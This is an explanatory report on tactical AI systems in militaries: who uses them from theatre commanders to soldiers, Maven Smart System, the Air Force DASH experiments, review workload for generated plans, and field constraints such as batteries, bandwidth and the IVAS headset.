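# Who should use tactical AI systems, from theatre commanders to individual soldiers, and what this means for design, training and data

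## What is a tactical AI system, and who uses one?

A tactical AI system is software or equipment that uses artificial intelligence to help plan or conduct fighting, whatever the user's rank. Examples include a tablet map that marks suspected enemy positions for a captain and a headquarters program that ranks possible targets for a general. Many are decision-support systems, which gather data and offer assessments or options that a person may accept or reject. Others, such as the steering software in an attack drone, act on their own output once a person has launched them.

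The first military decision-support systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the kinds of AI that militaries use. They followed hand-written rules, so the same input always gave the same output. For example, a program could calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). Newer systems use machine learning to find patterns in large sets of examples, such as labelled photographs of tanks. They can handle material for which nobody could write rules, but their mistakes are harder to foresee. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

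### What the systems do

The most familiar use is recognising objects in drone video or satellite pictures. A computer-vision model draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle, a weapon or a person. This is useful because there is far more imagery than people can review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS's guide to the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform.

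Fusing reports means combining data from different sensors into one picture. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the software company Palantir that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. According to the company, it alerts users when the data match conditions they have set. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether two reports are about the same object.

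Some systems also propose options. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. At higher levels of command, software can help draft a course of action, a complete option for carrying out a mission, which the commander can compare with others. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can answer questions in plain English and draft briefings. CSET cautions that they can also produce confident false statements and made-up justifications for them.

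Other systems guide drones. They may steer a drone through the last stretch of an attack after the pilot's radio link has failed, or coordinate a swarm. Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop discussing all these systems as one technology, because an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. They have a point, since invented text is a serious worry in a briefing tool but irrelevant to a homing device. The danger with a homing device is that it homes on the wrong object and nobody can call it back.

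The outputs also differ in how well a person can check them. *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), contrasts a model that identifies a tank with one that writes a plan. A person can check the tank label against the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether the plan will work. Even a plan that fails may have been the best one available.

### Why "tactical" covers a theatre commander's software

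American doctrine uses "tactical" more narrowly. The U.S. Army's main manual on operations, *FM 3-0* (2022), separates four levels of warfare: national strategic, theatre strategic, operational and tactical. At the tactical level, forces plan and carry out battles and engagements. A theatre commander, who directs the forces in a whole region, works mostly above that level, so under a strict reading of the manual the theatre's software would be operational or strategic.

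The levels overlap, however. The manual treats them as concepts without fixed boundaries and accepts that some commanders act at more than one. A corps, for instance, counts as a tactical command when it serves under another echelon in a campaign of several corps, as Clark, in *Overtasked & Overresourced*, points out. (The Army issued a new edition of the manual in March 2025, which Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, introduced to readers of *Small Wars Journal*; Clark, an artillery officer, works from that edition.)

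Shared software blurs the levels further. The Joint Staff in Washington and the regional commands use the same platform, where a user can move from a detected vehicle to a strike order without changing systems. A senior officer who approves a target there is taking part in a tactical act. Software that selects no targets may also have tactical effects. Nadibaidze and colleagues point to a "cascading effect", in which decisions about transport or personnel later affect how a force fights. For example, a program that schedules ammunition trucks helps determine which guns can fire. The test used here is therefore where a system's output ends up, which leaves some doubtful cases, mostly in logistics.

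### The echelons and the time each has

An echelon is a level of military command. The table lists the usual American echelons and their approximate sizes. Official figures differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives a corps 40,000 to 100,000 people, while the U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations* page gives it 20,000 to 40,000. Where the two sources differ, the table uses a range that covers both.

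| Echelon | Usual leader | People | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre army | General | 100,000–300,000 | Days to months |
| Corps | Lieutenant general | 20,000–100,000 | Plans two to five days ahead |
| Division | Major general | 10,000–16,000 | Plans 24 to 48 hours ahead |
| Brigade | Colonel | 1,500–4,700 | Hours, or minutes in contact |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 300–1,000 | Hours, or minutes in contact |
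| Company | Captain | 60–200 | Minutes |
| Platoon | Lieutenant | 16–50 | Minutes |
| Squad | Sergeant | 4–16 | Minutes or seconds |
| Crew or single soldier | – | A few, or one | Seconds |

The planning horizons for corps and division come from the doctrine Clark cites. In the 2022 manual, corps and divisions fight battles that last days or months, while brigades and smaller units fight engagements that last minutes or hours. Single decisions within an engagement are shorter still, and a tank crew that meets another tank has seconds to act.

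A planning horizon differs from the time available for a decision. A corps that plans four days ahead may have to respond within the hour when the enemy destroys a bridge. Planning horizons also vary within a headquarters. *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning* (Campbell and Fujinaka, 2025) describes three cells in a division staff: one plans the period from 120 to 72 hours ahead, another takes over from 72 to 24 hours, and a third runs the current fight in real time. The division therefore plans well beyond the 24 to 48 hours in the doctrine. Clark attributes part of this mismatch to the 96-hour cycle by which divisions request air support. "A division user" is too broad a description for software design, because a map that refreshes every second suits the officer running the current fight but is of little use to a colleague planning several days ahead.

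### Five kinds of user

Rank and echelon still leave open what a person does with a system. Five roles cover most of it.

The **commander** makes the decisions. Staff and technology may help, but one person remains accountable for success or failure, according to the *Introduction* to the battlegroup on The Cove, an Australian Army website. CSET also makes commanders responsible for setting when, where and in what context their units may use a decision-support system.

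The **staff officer** prepares the decision by gathering reports, comparing options and drafting orders. Pfaff expects AI to change this job considerably. Staffs have spent much of their effort assembling a picture of the battlefield. As machines do more of the sorting and matching, staffs spend more of their effort asking what the picture means and how much risk to accept.

The **operator** uses the system directly, while the commander acts on its output. Operators choose where a model searches, adjust its settings, and accept or correct its labels. CSET wants them to train on a system's limits as well as its abilities, and to pass examinations if they take part in lethal operations.

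The **soldier who supplies or receives information** usually has another job to do at the same time, such as driving or keeping watch. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that the field should send up far more data than it receives. Their example is a Ukrainian brigade intelligence officer whose screen shows only enemy markers, threat levels and confidence scores, while analysts at higher headquarters search the full feeds for patterns. That officer works well above squad level, so the case for trimming what a rifleman sees is presumably stronger.

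The **technician** maintains the models and the data, often far from the fighting. The work includes labelling images, retraining models, tracking error rates and repairing data links. It can take many people. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands helped label and organise the data for the Pentagon's early work on recognising objects in drone video. CSET also proposes a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to record failures and report them upwards. This officer could give operators and technicians a regular way to contact each other.

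One person may fill several roles. A squad's drone pilot is both an operator and a supplier of information, and a lieutenant with a tablet may be commander, staff and operator within the same minute.

### One vehicle report, from a drone to the theatre display

The following example is invented, though existing systems perform steps much like these.

At 06:10, a private in a reconnaissance squad flies a small drone over a wood. A recognition model in the hand controller draws a box around a shape under the trees and labels it "air-defence vehicle, 70%". The private sees live video, the box and a low-battery warning. The shape has tracks and something long folded along its roof, which could be a missile launcher or a crane. The private taps "confirm vehicle", types "maybe crane" and sends a still picture because the link is too weak to send video. All this takes about fifteen seconds.

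The **captain** commanding the company sees a red symbol on a tablet map, marking something three kilometres ahead. The symbol comes with a type and a time but no picture. The captain has a minute or two to decide whether to keep moving, and halts the lead platoon behind a ridge. A **driver** in that platoon sees the same symbol on a dashboard screen and stops.

At brigade, a **sergeant** operates the fusion software. It shows the still picture and a radar signal that another sensor picked up nearby forty minutes earlier, and suggests merging the two into one object. If the sergeant accepts, the label becomes "air-defence vehicle, 90%". The sergeant has to judge whether the signal came from the vehicle in the picture, because the higher figure is sound only if it did. The private's note is one click away, but the sergeant has thirty other reports waiting and accepts the merger without opening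 the note.

At division, a **staff officer** is preparing for a helicopter attack at 14:00. The helicopters can fly safely only once the enemy's air defences are weaker, a condition Campbell and Fujinaka also describe from a real exercise. The vehicle has therefore risen to the top of a list of forty. Beside it are three options: artillery, an attack drone, or another look with a different sensor. The software ranks artillery first because it is fastest. The officer checks ammunition, nearby houses and friendly positions, then writes a recommendation. The **division commander** reads two sentences, looks at one map and approves the strike.

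The **theatre commander** sees the vehicle only as part of a count. The display shows that the number of enemy air-defence vehicles in the region has risen from eleven to twelve, and an arrow suggests that the enemy has been moving them north for three days. The commander may send aircraft elsewhere because of the arrow.

A week later a **technician** in another country opens the still picture, the model's label, the private's note and a record of the sergeant's click. Later photographs show that the object was a recovery vehicle, a tracked machine with a crane for towing broken-down tanks. The technician adds the corrected picture to the training data. The model may improve with its next update, but the theatre's count stays at twelve until somebody sends the correction to the theatre as well.

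Everyone in the chain has been looking at parts of the same record. Pfaff calls this design object-based production. The system creates an entry for a person, place or thing and collects information from every level in it. Pfaff sorts that information into three layers, which roughly match the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Situational data, such as the still picture, come from sensors and weapons. Contextual data, such as the helicopter plan, tie events to an operation. Foundational data, such as terrain and supply networks, change slowly and give everyone a common reference. The private's doubt was in the record from the start, in a note the sergeant could have opened with one click. It had no effect because the sergeant did not open the note and the division then worked from the merged label.

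### Terms from human factors

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their use of equipment, and the practice of designing equipment accordingly. Six of its terms recur in discussions of tactical AI systems.

**Workload** is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and effort, relative to their capacity. The sergeant with thirty reports waiting has a high workload, and so does the private flying on a low battery. Clark quotes an Army research team's term for the extreme case, task saturation, in which several problems or requirements arise at once and a group's performance drops.

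**Situation awareness** is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the captain, this means knowing that a vehicle is in the wood, that it may threaten the company, and which road it would probably take. A red symbol shows that the vehicle is there, but little about the threat it poses or where it may go.

A **mental model** is a user's working idea of what a system does, when it can be relied on and how it fails. A sergeant who knows that the recognition model confuses cranes with launchers will open the private's note. Pfaff cites John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and theorist, who argued that every mental model of the world eventually drifts from reality. A user's mental model of software can become wrong overnight, when a technician installs an update.

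**Automation bias** means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The division's staff officer would show it by recommending artillery because the screen reads 90%, even though a picture open in the next window shows a crane. Matei and Reed note that the risk grows when a system has been reliable.

**Algorithm aversion** is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output even when they should follow it. After hearing about the crane, the captain might ignore every red symbol and miss a real launcher.

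**Calibrated trust** means relying on a system more or less depending on how reliable it is for the task at hand. Suppose the model names the vehicle correctly in 95 of 100 test pictures taken over open ground, but in only 60 of 100 taken over trees. A sergeant with calibrated trust acts quickly on the model's answer over open ground and asks for another look over trees. To do this, the sergeant must know both figures and be able to see which kind of picture is on the screen.

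## What do commanders and their staffs need from AI?

A headquarters receives thousands of labels like the one the sergeant checked, along with weather reports, ammunition counts and orders from above. Its staff must turn them into a few options for the commander. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated in 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. The figures are rough and Cukor has a stake in the remedy, but they point to a basic need to have the information in one place.

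### Maven Smart System from the user's side

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Such systems take in pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Yellow boxes mark possible targets that Maven's computer-vision models find. The map also shows friendly forces and nearby civilians. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff previously used eight or nine systems for this work and moved detections between them by hand.

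Different people use the map at different stages. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews and a visit to an exercise, describes how work passes from analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

An intelligence analyst starts with the yellow boxes, opening the picture, checking the label and correcting it if necessary. Analysts also need some control over the models. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched off algorithms that were performing badly. After a strike, an analyst looks at new pictures to judge its effects.

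A fires officer, who coordinates artillery, missiles and air strikes, starts with a target that an analyst has already checked. The officer sees which weapons are within reach, with a suggested ranking. Once a person approves the choice, Maven sends the target's details and the fire order to the artillery unit, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, CSET, July 2026). Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes one source of error.

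A commander mostly reads, asks questions and approves. Several headquarters under three- and four-star officers now brief directly from Maven instead of PowerPoint slides, so the commander sees current data and can ask to see the picture behind a symbol. The change may also remove a check, because a staff officer building a slide by hand might notice that a number looks wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people may cross-check less if they assume the software has already done it.

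Maven can restrict data and change its interface based on the user's role or security clearance. An analyst can therefore see the full image archive while the commander sees a short list.

### Six functions and four different displays

*Beyond Targeting* defines an AI decision-support system by six functions, all of which it must perform.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
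| Ingest | Collects many kinds of data and links related items | Connects sensor reports with weather, supply records and orders |
| Generate | Produces findings that suit each user's role | Gives an air defender and a supply planner different alerts |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer arranges a screen for one task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps after a decision | Formats and sends a fire order |
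| Share | Gives authorised users the data they may see | Removes secret details before an ally receives a report |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Passes a target to the artillery's own control software |

The report illustrates the "generate" function with four users. A tactical air defender should see possible air threats and the friendly units that could intercept them. A corps fires officer should see the likely threats in order of priority and the units best placed to attack each one. A logistics planner needs to know which units are most likely to run out of ammunition or other supplies, and how to resupply them. For a combatant commander at theatre level, the software should point out unusual enemy behaviour, assess the risk and suggest ways to reduce it or deter the enemy.

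Some of these outputs are easier to check than others, as with Pfaff's contrast between a tank label and a plan. The air defender can compare a track with the radar, and the logistics planner can call a unit to ask how many shells it has left. The combatant commander has no such test for "unusual", because that depends on what the software treats as normal and how far back its records go. A regional display therefore has to show that baseline. An alert that ships have left port means little until the commander knows how often they left port in the same month of earlier years.

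Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer the four cases as examples of what such software could do. They did not test the displays on users, so the list is a starting point for design and does not show how much information each person can absorb.

### Planning for aircraft three days ahead

Much of the work at headquarters is coordination rather than finding targets. The report's main example is the air tasking order, the daily document that sets out where every aircraft in a campaign goes and what it does. Each order takes 72 hours to prepare. Planners match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft and each aircraft to a crew, and then arrange refuelling, escorts and radio frequencies.

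The staff closes the target list 36 hours before the flights begin. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission. That mission may then need a different tanker or escort, and each change can force others in the plan. One of the two writers saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Staffs still do much of their work in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters often hold different versions. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another keeps using yesterday's target list, aircraft may still attack the building.

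Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have software allocate aircraft and recalculate the schedule, much as delivery companies do with vans and parcels. Experienced people would choose the weapons and plan the missions in detail. They expect the software to produce a schedule in minutes, but even this favourable estimate allows a few hours for people to review and revise it. The whole step takes 12 to 18 hours today.

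No such system exists yet, and the writers regard missing data about friendly forces as a bigger obstacle than the software. Still, the example shows that besides a recommendation, planners need one current version of the data and a way to see everything that changes when they move a single aircraft.

### Did 20 people really do the work of 2,000?

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that specialises in deploying quickly. The corps developed its version of the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. These began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets.

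Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which handled targets that had to be struck quickly. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell, in Probasco's words, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". *Beyond Targeting*, which Probasco co-wrote, later describes this as a 20-person team doing what had required a team of 2,000.

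The later wording makes the two groups sound more alike than the original does. "Benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included people who supported the 2003 cell from outside it, while the 20 are only those inside the new one. Many others supported the 20 as well. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. A fair comparison would count supporting staff for both cells or for neither.

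The setting also differed, since one cell fought a war and the other took part in exercises. Probasco does not say how the study measured performance, whether by number of targets, time per target or error rate. The comparison is good evidence that software can save a targeting cell a lot of searching, copying and requesting, but weak evidence for a ratio of exactly one hundred to one. It does not support cutting another headquarters by 99%.

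Even so, one of the corps's generals, Cogbill, gave Maven a grade of "C" at a 2024 conference and said the corps would welcome a better system, according to the military communications association AFCEA. CSIS says the software has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment and that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That number shows how much the system can handle, but not how many people the work required or how many of the targets were correct.

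In the corps's process, people still checked the model's labels, chose or dismissed targets, granted permission, fired the weapons and assessed the damage. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each person if 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else. A person can confirm a clear picture of a tank in 72 seconds, but would struggle to investigate an unclear one.

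### From one corps to the whole Marine Corps

The 18th Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract to extend it from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024).

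By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. CSIS puts the 2026 figure at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated this from Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using it by then.

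In September 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps' press release *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a licence for "all Marines". Its instructions to units, *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), were narrower. They named the commands that could join, limited them to the Pentagon's secret-level network and left the reserves for later.

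A new agreement on October 1, 2026 removed those limits. Terrill, a contributor to *Military Times*, reports that all Marine commands, including the reserves, can now use Maven on any applicable network, and that people at any echelon with authorised access can have accounts. Use is much lower than access. About 5,500 Marines, a few per cent of the service, used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026.

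Maven has gained a wider range of users and uses. Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was finding uses for Maven in supply, readiness and budget data, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) notes that several people who spoke to reporters questioned the early effects of making Maven central to command.

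This spread makes the early evidence less applicable to today's users. The 18th Airborne Corps had artillery specialists who helped design the software and could speak to its engineers during exercises. A reserve supply officer who opens Maven once a month has neither advantage, so the 20-person cell's performance is a poor guide to that officer's.

### The three DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI on a narrower job in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks during a fight. In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build and test their tools.

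DASH 1, in April, looked at what a crew could do about something it had detected, such as launching a strike, mounting a rescue or delivering supplies. Four companies and an Air Force software team worked with American and Canadian battle managers, who first handled a simulated battle unaided and then faced similar situations with the new tools. Average decision time fell seven-fold, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions with an error rate close to that of humans, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Because the unaided round always came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

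**DASH 2**, in July, involved six companies and an Air Force team. The task was to choose the best available weapon system for a target. An airman who took part said this took about ten minutes without AI, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The software ranked the options, often giving reasons. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that it produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone.

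Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said the software was 16 times as fast. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as fast per plan. Both officials' comparisons exclude the time a person needs to check the plans.

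The checking was necessary. Henley reports that the software made errors about as often as humans did, and that one change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude said that some plans were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example, in which the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A reviewer could easily miss such an error, because the aircraft, weapon and target might all look right.

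In **DASH 3**, in September, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British personnel to produce complete courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and the Air Force judged 48% of them "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

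The 97% is the score for one of the seven tools. Henley gives no scores for the other six, and the 48% appears to cover the human plans as a group. The gap might be smaller if the best tool were compared with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

Ohlund also told reporters that the experiment took people outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space systems and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people forgot some of it under pressure. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the company with the best tool had reorganised all the spreadsheets and text so that its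 software could read them. The winning side was therefore a program plus the developers who had prepared its data. A headquarters could realistically use software this way if it had time to prepare the data before a battle.

Henley's account does not define "viable and tactically valid". Claude's comments on DASH 2 suggest that a viable plan is one that a force could carry out with the weapons and sensors it has, in the conditions it faces. On that reading, a viable plan may still be a poor choice, and nobody fired a weapon to test it. The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully model weather effects such as a closed airfield, so staff announced them manually. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the problem with clouds.

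One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a useful place to start. Her description may be a better guide to the tools' present role than either percentage. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force began combining several tools in a larger experiment in 2026 and again observed faster decisions.

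### The time it takes to review 300 plans

In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem and nearly 17 hours to review one company's full set. To keep up with one company's tool, a headquarters would need about 17 people working only on reviewing its solutions.

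The time available is a more useful guide to how many plans the display should show. An officer with twenty problems to solve in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to glance at 18 plans for ten seconds each or examine three for a minute each. Ten seconds may be enough to reject an aircraft that is too far away, but it is probably too short to notice that cloud will block an infrared sensor. For problems of this kind, the display should therefore reduce 300 plans to about three.

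The number of plans that people review also determines how much time the software saves. By Claude's figures, a crew without AI needs 16 minutes. With AI, the computing takes eight seconds. If review then takes three minutes, the crew finishes about five times as fast as it would without AI, but if review takes 50 minutes, it needs about three times as long.

Choosing the three plans at random would be risky. If 70% of the plans are valid, as with the DASH 2 tool before its correction, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are valid is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If 97% are valid, the chance rises to 91%, but nine of the original 300 plans would still be faulty.

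Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software has no information about clouds, all three plans may contain the same mistake. Ranking can also move faulty plans towards the top. A plan that ignores clouds leaves out the extra radar aircraft needed to find the target, so it appears to need less time and fewer resources than a plan that accounts for the weather.

### What the commander's display should do

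The software can first remove plans that use a weapon out of range, ammunition the unit does not have or a route through forbidden airspace. It can also group plans that are nearly the same, because forty versions of an artillery strike that differ by a few seconds give the commander only one real choice.

The software then has to rank the remaining plans by the commander's priorities. DASH 2 tools could already do this to some extent. The priorities should be visible and easy to change, because the fastest plan may use the last of the ammunition or put an aircrew at greater risk. The commander should also know when the ranking is close, for example when giving safety slightly more weight would move the fourth plan into first place.

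To make the plans easy to compare, each should answer the same questions. The following table uses the earlier example of the vehicle in the wood, with invented figures.

| | Artillery | Attack drone | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 minutes | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost | 12 shells | One drone | Time on a busy sensor |
| Depends on | The label being right | A radio link and a clear view | A gap in the trees |
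| If the label is wrong | Nobody can recall the shells | The pilot may see the crane and turn away | The staff find out before any strike |

A list ranked only by speed puts artillery first. The bottom row gives the commander a reason to wait 15 minutes, since the helicopters do not leave until 14:00. It also lets the commander consider the private's doubt, even if nobody has opened the note.

The display should also name the person who can approve each plan. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that air battle managers prepare options involving space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out. A plan generated in one minute may wait an hour for another headquarters to approve it.

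### What filtering can hide

A filter that uses wrong data can remove a good plan. If a squadron has not recorded that a pilot is qualified to use a certain missile, the software may discard every plan that depends on that pilot. The commander then sees three reasonable options and cannot tell that there was a better one.

Claude said that people would sometimes have to add a little to a plan to make it viable. A pass-or-fail filter would delete a strike plan that lacks a refuelling aircraft, while a better filter would keep it and mark it "needs a tanker".

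Filters may also remove the unfamiliar options that make the software useful. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the RC-135, a large reconnaissance plane, came to mind when something needed investigating. DASH 2 made Mucheberger consider a satellite, which could do the job without endangering a crew. If a headquarters sets the software to prefer assets it controls, the software may never show the satellite. One way to prevent this is to reserve one of the three places on the screen for the best plan of a different kind.

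The staff also need a record of what the software removed and why. For example, the record might show that the software grouped 190 plans as near-duplicates, rejected 62 as out of range and rejected 45 because of cloud, leaving three. A commander with three minutes has no time to read the 45 plans rejected for cloud, but a weather officer who knows that the sky cleared an hour ago can see at once that the software should reconsider them.

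## What changes when the user is a soldier in the field?

A rifleman on patrol has no staff specialist, such as a weather officer, to catch the software's mistakes. The soldier must judge whatever it displays, often within seconds, while watching the trees, carrying a rifle and listening to the radio. Seeing three options side by side helps a division commander, but a soldier who stops to compare them under fire could be killed.

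### Hands, eyes and ears already in use

A soldier needs both hands to fire a rifle, and gloves make a touchscreen awkward. While a soldier looks at a tablet for three seconds, nobody is watching their part of the treeline. At night, a bright screen can give away the soldier's position and spoil their night vision.

A display in front of the eyes removes the need to look down, but the wearer still has to take in what it shows. Wong, a former platoon leader, recalls in *Inside Anduril and Meta's quest to make smart glasses for warfare* (2026) using a radio that ran three channels. When two people spoke at once, Wong lost track of both and probably of the surroundings too. A map, drone video and target boxes would give the wearer even more to follow.

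These limits favour a nearly empty display. A soldier can read an arrow and "300 m" at a glance, but not a sentence. An alert should interrupt only if it would change what the soldier does in the next few seconds, for example because a friendly patrol has moved into the line of fire. Supply updates can wait until the soldier asks for them.

The defence company Anduril has built a similar idea into the controls of its new headset. A short press of a button brings up basic information, a long press adds detail, and letting go clears the view, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026).

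Tiredness makes all of this harder, though it may affect soldiers' judgement about what to shoot more than their aim. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, mental fatigue worsened the decisions of soldiers firing rifles at silhouettes up to 100 metres away. In *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks*, sleep loss did not change shooting accuracy, although some earlier studies had found that it did. Soldiers are most tempted to rely on software that suggests targets when they are tired, which is also when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

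### Weight, batteries and weak links

American soldiers already carry more than 45 kilograms of equipment, and more powerful processors need bigger batteries, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. As a rough estimate, a device that draws 10 watts uses 720 watt-hours over a three-day mission, which requires 3.6 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries at a typical density of about 200 watt-hours per kilogram. If a larger model raised the draw to 30 watts, the batteries would weigh nearly 11 kilograms.

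Memory also limits which models a soldier's device can run. A language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte. A model with 400 billion would take up 200 gigabytes, far more than the working memory of a computer worn on a soldier's belt. The device therefore has to run a small model, such as one that recognises a few dozen kinds of vehicle, or a language model with a narrow task.

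Headquarters can avoid this problem by running large models in a distant data centre. Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, says that works well at a home base but becomes harder at lower echelons. "The things I deploy today in the cloud, I can't deploy at the edge," he said, according to ExecutiveGov.

Suppose a platoon's radio link carries 50 kilobits a second. A 200-byte position report takes a small fraction of a second to send, and a compressed picture of 100 kilobytes takes 16 seconds. One minute of ordinary video, recorded at 2 megabits a second, takes 40 minutes. The soldier's device should therefore analyse video itself and send only a label, a position and perhaps one picture.

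Weak links also leave old information on the screen. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels five kilometres in ten minutes, so a red symbol from before the link failed may mark a place the enemy has already left. The symbol should show its age or fade as it gets older, because a soldier might otherwise assume a road is safe when the map shows no enemy on it.

### IVAS, from contract to storage

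The US Army's most expensive attempt to work within these limits was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025), the Army gave Microsoft an agreement in November 2018 worth up to $22 billion over ten years to develop IVAS from the HoloLens, a commercial headset that overlays computer images on the wearer's view.

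The Army wanted one headset for training, rehearsing and fighting, and planned to equip more than 100,000 close-combat soldiers with it. The headset combined a see-through display with a compass, a map, and thermal and low-light sensors. It also showed the view from the soldier's rifle sight over a wireless link. Each soldier also wore a small computer, a radio and three batteries. The headset could eventually have displayed AI output, and Anduril partnered with Microsoft to add software that detects, tracks and classifies nearby objects.

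In December 2020 the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, but required it to fix problems from earlier tests before the main demonstration. After soldiers tried new versions in April and July 2021, the Army postponed that demonstration from September 2021 to May and June 2022. A trial in March 2022 tested a better display. Picture quality varied from one headset to the next, and soldiers were no happier with the sensors or with their own ability to detect and recognise the enemy.

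DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the demonstration at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, alone, in pairs and as squads. They fired on each range by day and by night, once with IVAS and once without.

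The company had more success on its missions with the old equipment. On the range for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them with IVAS than with the old equipment. The range result is stronger evidence because the soldiers repeated the same exercise with both sets of equipment. There were only three missions, so the difference in success could partly reflect luck or the order of the missions.
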